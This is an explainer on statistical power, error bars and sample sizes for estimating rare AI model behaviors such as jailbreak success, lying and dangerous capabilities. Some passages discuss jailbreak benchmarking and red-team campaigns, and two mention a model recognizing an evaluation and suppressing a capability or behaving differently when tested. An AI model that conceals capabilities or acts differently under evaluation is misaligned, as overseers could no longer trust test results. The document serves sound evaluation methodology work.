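# Statistical power and sample size when measuring rare model behaviors

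## What a measured rate of behavior refers to

Measuring rare model behaviors, a part of AI safety research, means estimating how often an AI model does something harmful or strange, such as lying to a user, explaining how to make a weapon or cheating on a task. Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece and can also operate software as agents. The rates are often a few percent and sometimes far lower, so chance strongly affects the result, and a study that is too small may record no instances of the behavior. Researchers in medicine, psychology and survey research have long faced the same problem. They plan the size of a study in advance using statistical power, the probability that the study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real.

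To judge whether a study was large enough, a reader needs to know what its percentage is a percentage of. This is often unclear in AI evaluations.

### From a prompt to a percentage

A measurement begins with a prompt, one fixed input or scenario that the researcher gives to the model. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, at lower temperatures it favors the more likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and the same prompt can produce a different answer with a new seed. A sample is one such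 answer, or one full run of an agent working through many steps.

A grader then decides whether each sample shows the behavior. The grader may be a person, a rule such as a keyword search, or another AI model. The percentage is the number of flagged samples divided by the total number of samples. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. Chance can affect several steps of such a procedure. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, lists hardware, the agent's environment and grading as sources of variation in addition to sampling.

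Some of these settings also change the quantity being measured. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly varies uniformly across questions from one third to one. At temperature 1, the model gets two thirds of the answers right on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the more probable answer, and the average rises to three quarters. A rare behavior can disappear entirely, as a one-token answer with a probability of 2 percent does at temperature zero.

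The choice of grader can matter even more. Jailbreaks are ways of rewording a harmful request so that a model will not refuse it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares eight of them on three models. The average success rate was 68.3 percent under one grading procedure, 26.8 percent under another and 20.0 percent under a third. Including the original, unreworded requests in the average lowered the 68.3 percent to 62.1 percent.

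### Four quantities from the same data

The estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to estimate, and the percentage calculated from the data is an estimate of it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreak studies commonly compare estimates of different estimands. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would not make that comparison valid. In their framework, the estimand depends on the population of prompts, the criterion for success, the test conditions and the rule for combining many samples into one number.

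On its own, that rule can be read in several ways. Let pᵢ, the per-sample rate on prompt i, be the probability that a single sample from that prompt shows the behavior. A study with m prompts and k samples from each can be used to estimate four different quantities.

| Estimand | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample rate on one prompt | pᵢ | How often does this prompt produce the behavior? |
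| Average over a fixed prompt set | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m | How often does the behavior appear on these m prompts? |
| Average over a population of prompts | mean of p over all prompts of the kind under study | How often does it appear on prompts like these? |
| Share of prompts with any occurrence | share of prompts on which at least one of k samples shows the behavior | On how many prompts does it appear in k tries? |

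If three prompts have per-sample rates of 0, 2 and 40 percent, the average rate over this fixed set is 14 percent. With five samples per prompt, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is zero for the first prompt, 9.6 percent for the second and 92.2 percent for the third, so the expected share of prompts with any occurrence is 34 percent. With fifty samples per prompt, that share rises to 55 percent for the same model. A share of prompts therefore means little without the number of samples per prompt, and the same holds for the k-attempt metrics common in jailbreak research.

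*SafeTune* (2026) tested small open models on 137 prompts, with three samples per prompt, and reported both the share of prompts that led to at least one harmful response and the share of all responses that were harmful. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, these were 74.5 percent and 46.7 percent. Llama3.2 1B and Deepseek-R1 1.5B gave harmful responses on a similar number of prompts, 10 and 8 respectively. But 5.6 percent of Llama's responses were harmful, nearly twice Deepseek's 2.9 percent, because Llama's failures recurred more often on the same prompts.

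The average over a fixed set of prompts and the average over a population usually have the same point estimate but different uncertainty. Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random selection from a much larger, unobserved "super-population", so a different selection would have given a different average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use both quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy (for the fixed set) and generalized accuracy (for the population). Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of prompts, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. The fixed set is enough for a developer who reruns the same prompts after every update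 to check for regressions, but a claim that a model "lies in 3 percent of conversations" requires an estimate for the population.

### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic announced in *Claude 2* (2023) that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test on harmful prompts, but gave no counts. The model card, a technical document about the release, did include some counts, which Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Anthropic had set aside 328 prompts for testing, and on four of them (1.2 percent) the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 1,640, and the card does not report how many of those responses were harmful.

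If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts account for at least 4 and at most 20 harmful responses. The per-sample rate is then between 0.24 and 1.22 percent, a fivefold range. Kaur reports from the card that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, which narrows the range only slightly. If Anthropic flagged prompts by some other rule, such as an average score over the five responses, these limits no longer hold, because the other 324 prompts might have produced harmful responses too.

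Kaur objects that users receive responses, so a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response, while the card supports only the rate per prompt. The objection is sound, and Anthropic could have addressed it by printing one more count.

### Chance, error bars and power

Suppose a researcher draws 200 samples from one prompt and the grader flags six of them, or 3 percent. If every sample has the same probability p of showing the behavior, and no sample influences another, the number of flagged samples follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k hits in n samples is

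C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If the true rate really is 3 percent, a repeat of the test gives exactly six hits only about 16 percent of the time. About 6 percent of the time it gives two or fewer, and the researcher would report a rate of 1 percent or less for the same model.

The standard error measures this scatter as the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For a binomial rate it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or 1.2 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95 percent. The simplest procedure adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.6 to 5.4 percent, but it becomes unreliable when hits are few. For the four flagged prompts of Claude 2, Kaur uses an exact binomial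 method and gets 0.33 to 3.09 percent. This interval treats the 328 prompts as the independent units. The 1,640 responses are not independent, since five of them share each prompt, so an interval based on them would need clustered standard errors.

Researchers often want to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new model lies more than the old one. A false positive means finding a difference that does not exist, and a false negative means missing a real one. (The same terms describe a grader that flags a sample without the behavior or misses one with it.) Power is one minus the probability of a false negative. The simplest example is a test of whether a model shows a behavior at all. If the per-sample rate is 1 percent, 100 independent samples contain at least one occurrence with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, so the test has 63 percent power. With 300 samples, the power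 is 95 percent.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory of statistical power in the 1930s. From the 1960s, the psychologist Jacob Cohen urged social scientists to use it, because their studies were often too small for the effects they were looking for. The consequences were more serious in medicine. Kaur recounts that early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. The failures that followed, including thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, led regulators to require trials with adequate power and a plan registered in advance.

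Researchers began applying these statistical methods to language model evaluations late. Miller, of Anthropic, complained that the industry habitually printed the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than noise. He proposed treating evaluations as experiments, which meant publishing a standard error next to each score and using power analysis to check whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis of interest.

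### Rare behavior at deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. The table compares a test of 1,000 independent samples with a billion uses and assumes that the per-sample rate is the same in both.

| Per-sample rate | Chance that the test sees the behavior at least once | Expected occurrences in a billion uses |
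|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If a behavior occurs in one of every million responses, about 999 out of 1,000 tests that each sample 1,000 responses will find nothing, yet the behavior will still occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. This hardly matters if the behavior is an impolite answer, but even one occurrence may be too many if it is giving usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

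The same average can also describe very different models. One model might show the behavior once in a million samples on every prompt, while another shows it every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both produce about a thousand occurrences in a billion uses. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of observing the behavior in the first model but only a 0.1 percent chance in the second, because the sample must include a prompt that triggers the behavior. Sampling the other prompts more times does not help. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of prompts whose per-sample rate exceeds some threshold from the aggregate risk, which is the probability that the behavior appears at least once when the model responds once to each of n prompts. In their account, much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with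 the highest rates.

### Test prompts and deployment prompts

The table is based on the assumption that the rate in use equals the rate in the test. Test data alone cannot justify this, so an assumption linking the test prompts to those in real use has to come from elsewhere. Kaur gives a short proof using a model that misbehaves only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test of practically any size can find no misbehavior, even though the model misbehaves in nearly every real conversation.

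A measured rate can also be higher than the deployment rate. The deployment rate is the average of the per-sample rates on each kind of prompt, weighted by that kind's share of traffic. If a model fails on 5 percent of adversarial prompts and never on others, and one in 10,000 user prompts is adversarial, the deployment rate is five in a million. Using the 5 percent as a forecast would overstate that rate ten-thousandfold. Anthropic described the prompts in its Claude 2 test as a "large representative set of harmful prompts", which doesn't specify what share of traffic is harmful.

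Kaur also tried to measure the gap by comparing two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a textual similarity score, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than the proof because different texts may still draw the same behavior from a model. The real queries also came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how far the test sets are from actual attackers' requests, as Kaur concedes.

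In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test can bring the two closer, but not if usage changes over time. A more direct approach is to test on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. This requires only the more plausible assumption that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

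A predicted rate can also be checked after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behavior before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made retrospective predictions for related models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Outside auditors, who have no access to private traffic, would do somewhat worse. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with the public conversation collection WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

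Even with identical prompts, the rate of a behavior can differ between testing and real use if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently in it. The replayed conversations are much harder to recognize as tests than traditional test sets are. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, the model labeled 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic as evaluations, but almost 100 percent of traditional test sets. However, OpenAI does not expect the replay method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a behavior just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

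## Error bars and upper limits when few or no failures are seen

For k hits in n samples, the measured rate is p̂ = k/n, and the textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the Central Limit Theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. About 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. But when there are few hits, the possible results cluster near zero, and a symmetric curve fits them badly.

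### The textbook interval near zero

A model that shows a behavior in 1 percent of its samples has a 37 percent chance of producing 100 samples without it. But if a grader flags none of the 100 samples, the measured rate and its standard error are both zero. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 percent, as if the test had proved that the behavior never occurs.

With one hit in 100, the standard error is just under 1 percentage point and the interval runs from −0.95 to 2.95 percent. The lower limit is negative whenever k is less than 3.84n/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. One, two or three hits therefore give a negative lower limit in any test of 14 or more samples, however large.

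Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values but leaves a worse problem, poor coverage. Coverage is the share of repeated tests whose interval contains the true rate, and it should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval. If the true rate is 1 percent and each test has 100 samples, 37 percent of tests have no hits. Their intervals run from 0 to 0 and miss the true rate, so actual coverage is 63 percent. Coverage is also 63 percent with 1,000 samples and a true rate of 0.1 percent, because the expected number of hits is again one.

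Coverage does not improve steadily with more samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the coverage of the textbook interval for a true rate of 0.5 percent. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 samples, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. With 591 samples, the interval for a single failure extends just past 0.5 percent. With 592, it ends just below 0.5 percent, so it no longer contains the true rate in the 15 percent of tests that find exactly one failure.

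Many textbooks warn readers to use the formula only if the expected numbers of hits and non-hits are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this condition without already knowing the true rate. Even when the condition holds, coverage can fall to 87.5 percent with a minimum of 5 and to 92.6 percent with a minimum of 10, however large the test.

### Intervals for small counts

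Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which is why it collapses at zero. Wilson calculated it from the candidate true rate p instead. His interval contains every p for which the distance between p̂ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

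(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When none of n samples shows a failure, the Wilson score interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). With 100 samples and 95 percent confidence (z = 1.96), the upper limit is 3.84/103.84, or 3.70 percent.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. For k observed hits, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is the true rate at which k or fewer hits would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more hits would have that probability. For 0 hits in 100 samples, the upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 3.62 percent. Coverage is at least 95 percent for every true rate and sample size.

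A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, k hits in n samples give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent and gives parameters ½ + k and ½ + n − k. Cutting 2.5 percent of the probability from each end leaves a 95 percent credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate lies in this interval with 95 percent probability. For a confidence interval, the 95 percent is instead how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions.

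| Method | 0 hits in 100 | 1 hit in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0 to 0% | −0.95 to 2.95% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.70% | 0.18 to 5.45% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3.62% | 0.03 to 5.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03 to 3.59% | 0.24 to 5.39% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.00 to 2.47% | 0.11 to 4.58% |

The four better methods roughly agree on the upper limit, which usually matters most for safety, but each has weaknesses at very low rates. With the uniform prior, the interval for zero hits in 100 samples begins at 0.025 percent. If the true rate is 0.01 percent, about 99 percent of such tests find no hits, and their intervals all lie entirely above the true rate. An analyst who sees no hits should therefore leave the full 5 percent in the upper tail and report only an upper limit. Wilson's interval has a similar problem at one hit, where its lower limit is 0.18 percent. If the true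 rate is just below that, the interval covers it only 84 percent of the time.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 samples. For larger tests they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two hits and two non-hits to the data and then applies the textbook formula. This works for moderate rates, but for 0 of 100 it gives −0.7 to 4.6 percent, which includes impossible negative rates. Wilson or Jeffreys is therefore the better choice for rare behaviors at any sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary, but a developer who promises that a rate is below some level has good reason to accept the extra width because coverage is guaranteed.

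### The dispute over the Central Limit Theorem

Miller recommended the Central Limit Theorem for any evaluation with "a large number of questions". He did not define "large", and his invented example included a coding test with 164 questions. He considered the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at random, unnecessary in ordinary cases. He concluded from a power calculation that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions.

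Many new tests are far smaller because expert-written questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions one with 15 competition math problems and another with 75 machine learning contests. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that evaluations need error bars but reject his formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Their main evidence is a simulation with known true rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The textbook 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. The bootstrap also fell short of 95 percent. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals came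 close to 95 percent at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the textbook method gave some models error bars of zero width and others error bars extending past 0 or 100 percent.

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the success rates from the same distribution as the prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with other distributions and with fixed success rates of 50, 80 and 95 percent. The Bayesian intervals were then sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook interval. Wilson's interval does not use a prior, so its success did not depend on a match between the prior and the simulated rates.

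However, none of the fixed rates was rare. A 95 percent success rate is a 5 percent failure rate, and the uniform distribution puts only 1 percent of its draws below a rate of 1 percent. The 92.5 percent figure averages mostly over moderate rates, where the textbook formula works fairly well. For 100 samples and a true rate of 1 percent, the relevant figure is the 63 percent calculated above.

The textbook interval works well for the large tests Miller mainly had in mind. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the textbook interval is 67.2 to 72.8 percent and Wilson's is 67.1 to 72.8 percent. Bowyer and colleagues are right that small tests need better methods, and they also point out that these methods take almost no computing time. Their slowest calculation took 200 milliseconds, and a standard Python library includes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

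For rare behaviors, however, "a few hundred" is too lenient, since even 1,000 samples are too few when the rate is 0.1 percent. Bowyer and colleagues write that they worded their title to avoid implying a fixed threshold. The number of hits is a better guide than the number of samples. Even with ten hits in 10,000 samples, the textbook interval is 0.04 to 0.16 percent, noticeably lower than Wilson's 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

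### Standard errors drawn as error bars

A correct standard error can still mislead when it appears in a chart. Miller suggests printing it in parentheses below the score, where a reader can multiply it by 1.96. Many AI developers draw it as a bar extending one standard error either side of the score, which covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time under the normal approximation. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that readers treat these bars as almost certain to contain the true value.

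Arawjo found standard errors in published results from Google DeepMind and in charts from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic and Scale AI had published error bars without explaining clearly what they showed. The only report he found with error bars showing 95 percent intervals was by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Still, any error bars are progress, since only 16 percent of the 445 AI benchmark papers in a count he cites included a statistical test.

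Readers often compare two models by whether their error bars overlap. Suppose both estimates have the same standard error, s, and the bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, the estimates differ by 2s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference is 1.41 times its standard error. Estimates for two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16 percent of the time. If the bars show 95 percent intervals, the estimates differ by 3.92s, which would happen about 0.6 percent of the time. A gap between standard-error bars is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and two models may still differ when their 95 percent intervals overlap slightly.

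Doubling the length of the bar, as Arawjo suggests, works for large tests with moderate rates. For the six hits in 200 samples from the earlier example, a standard-error bar runs from 1.8 to 4.2 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.4 to 6.4 percent and extends much further above the observed rate than below it. With no hits, the standard-error bar has zero length, so doubling it has no effect.

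### The rule of three

When a test finds no hits, the useful number is an upper limit: the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. If each sample independently shows the behavior with probability p, all n samples are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.

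For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can only conclude that its rate is probably below 3 percent.

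The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n when n trials produce no failures. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10 percent and the exact limit is 9.5 percent. With 10, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact limit is 26 percent, so it errs on the cautious side. If the test produces one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

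The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5 percent chance of error on one side. For 0 failures in 100 trials, the exact one-sided limit is 2.95 percent. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5 percent on that side, so its upper limit is 3.62 percent. Both are legitimate, but they differ by almost a quarter, so a report should state which one it gives. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the one-sided limit is 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

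Solving the same equation for n tells a researcher in advance how many clean samples a claim requires:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To claim a failure rate below 1 percent, a researcher needs 299 samples with no failures. A claim of below 0.1 percent requires 2,995, and a claim of below 0.01 percent requires 29,956. Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a test that finds no failures in a model that does fail at the rate in question. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 59.4 percent chance of showing no failures on a 520-prompt test. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test suites Kaur examined, the chance is still 12.2 percent.

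### Testing whether a capability is absent

The clean-run requirement is the simplest case of a more general test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, note that one success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but failures do not show that it cannot. Because no finite test can prove a success rate of exactly zero, they define absence as a rate below a chosen threshold p₀ and ask when the data justify that conclusion.

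The null hypothesis is that the rate is p₀ or higher. After observing k successes in n trials, the evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the probability of k or fewer successes would be at most 5 percent at a rate of exactly p₀. With k = 0 and p₀ = 1 percent, this again requires 299 trials. A test with more trials can allow some successes, which greatly increases its power, the chance that a model with a truly low rate passes.

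| Successes allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

An evaluator who plans for exactly 299 trials will fail a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent about a quarter of the time, even though that rate is a tenth of the threshold. The evaluator must also choose the number of permitted successes beforehand, because running 299 trials, seeing one success and then extending the test to 473 would raise the chance of a false pass above 5 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, which allows planned looks at the data and needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

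Testing many capabilities increases the chance of at least one false conclusion. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each appearing at a rate of exactly 1 percent, and the evaluator runs 299 separate trials for each, at least one capability will go undetected about 40 percent of the time. One remedy the two researchers propose is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed an error rate of only 0.5 percent and needs 528 trials with no detections instead of 299. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

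### Upper limits and best guesses

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. Suppose a model produces no failures in 300 samples from each of ten categories of harm. The 95 percent upper limit for each category's failure rate is about 1 percent, so the ten limits add up to about 10 percent. The 95 percent upper limit for the sum of the ten rates, S, is only about 1 percent, because the probability of seeing no failures in any of the 3,000 samples is approximately e^(−300S), which falls to 5 percent when S is 1 percent.

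Comparing one model's measured rate with another's upper limit can mislead. If an old model had one hit in 1,000 samples and a new one had none in 300, the old model's measured rate is 0.1 percent and the new model's upper limit is 1 percent. Comparing these two figures makes the new model look ten times worse, although nothing in the data suggests that it is.

A Bayesian analysis provides an estimate of the failure rate as well as an upper limit, but when no failures are seen the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 100 trials without a failure, the average rate is 0.98 percent under the uniform prior and 0.50 percent under the Jeffreys prior, though both priors are supposed to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use a prior based on what the analyst actually knows. It also warns against deliberately cautious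 figures, which can lead to worse decisions later, because "It is better to be candid than conservative". In AI safety, however, a developer may know little about the failure rate and have a strong incentive to choose a favorable prior. Bowyer and colleagues kept to uniform priors partly because the choice of a more specific one can be arbitrary. A developer who does use an informative prior can also publish the upper limit computed without it, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

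### A clean run as evidence

Kaur asks how far a clean run should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model has an elevated rate p, or that it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean run of n samples it is

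((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds of the elevated rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward. With 520 samples and p = 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who gave the elevated rate a 50 percent probability before the test should lower it only to 44 percent. With p = 1 percent, the ratio is 0.073, and the same person should lower it to 7 percent.

For small p, reducing the odds by a factor of F requires about 2 × ln(F)/p clean samples. Kaur uses the exact formula to list how many samples different claims require, alongside the number that keeps false certification below 5 percent.

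| Claim after a clean run | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts at even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, those odds must fall a hundredfold before release is better. Kaur assumes a practical maximum of 100,000 independent trials, which is too few to support any claim in the last column. For those claims, a smaller run with no failures supports only an upper limit. A laboratory that sees no failures in 520 prompts, on a behavior with a suspected rate of 0.01 percent, can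 report an upper limit of one in 174. Kaur argues that it should report this limit instead of announcing that it observed no harmful outputs.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run containing one hit, and concludes that the clean run is the stronger evidence above a certain rate, which is p = 0.13 percent for 520 samples. At p = 1 percent, a model with the elevated rate would produce 5.2 hits on average and one with the acceptable rate 2.6, so both results favor the acceptable rate, the clean run more strongly. At p = 0.1 percent, the two results point in opposite directions. The hit is then the stronger evidence because it raises the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.54, while the clean run lowers them by a factor of 1.30.

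### Assumptions behind the likelihood ratio

The sample sizes in Kaur's table are large because the two rates being compared are only a factor of two apart, which makes them hard to distinguish. For p = 1 percent, a tenfold fall in the odds of p against the alternative takes 458 clean samples if the alternative is 0.5 percent, 2,281 if it is 0.9 percent, and only about 230 if it is close to zero. The factor of two makes sense when a developer claims to have halved a rate. When testing whether a model has a dangerous tendency at all, an acceptable rate far below p is more natural, and a clean run is then more informative than it is under the table's assumption.

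Comparing only two hypotheses also ignores all the other rates a model might have. Suppose an evaluator considers rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent equally likely before the test and then sees 1,000 clean samples. The updated probabilities are about 0.002, 16, 40 and 44 percent. The test practically eliminates the highest rate but hardly distinguishes between the two lowest. The average rate falls from 0.28 to 0.021 percent, a factor of 13. Comparing only 0.01 and 0.005 percent on the same data would give a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and make the test look almost worthless. Kaur is still right that small tests cannot certify very low rates, but they can rule out high rates, which may account for most of the expected harm.

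The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Related prompts tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a run with no failures more likely at any given average failure rate, and therefore weaker evidence that the rate is low. Trials are harder to count in red-teaming, where an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last response. Kaur treats such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

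A single campaign can nevertheless provide strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90 percent of models with the dangerous capability and 10 percent of acceptable ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Getting equally strong evidence from fixed prompts, with p = 0.1 percent and an alternative of 0.05 percent, would take about 4,400 clean samples. But if the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of both kinds of model, the ratio is 1 and its failure provides no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To estimate the success rate against models with the capability, an evaluator must run the same campaign on a positive control, a model known to have it. Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports that rate. Even a good control gives too high a figure if the model under test detects the evaluation and suppresses the capability.

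## Sample sizes for comparing two low rates

A researcher needs about 4,670 samples from each model to show that a new model has halved an old model's failure rate of 1 percent. Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1 percent takes only 299 samples, provided none of them is a failure. The comparison needs more samples because chance affects both measured rates and the true rates differ by only half a percentage point.

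### The formula for two proportions

Suppose the researcher draws n independent samples from each of two models with true rates p₁ and p₂. The variances of two independent estimates add up, so the standard error of the measured difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

The usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. For 80 percent power, the measured gap has to pass that threshold in 80 percent of repetitions. A normally distributed estimate lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center 80 percent of the time. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

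n = (zₐ + zᵦ)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

with zₐ = 1.96 and zᵦ = 0.84. The first factor, about 7.85, depends only on the error rates the researcher will accept. A one-sided test lowers zₐ to 1.645, and 95 percent power raises zᵦ to 1.645. The second factor is the random variation of a single sample from each model. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many samples. *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, gives a slightly longer version that uses the average of the two rates in the false-positive term. At low rates the two versions hardly differ (4,673 against 4,670 samples for a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent).

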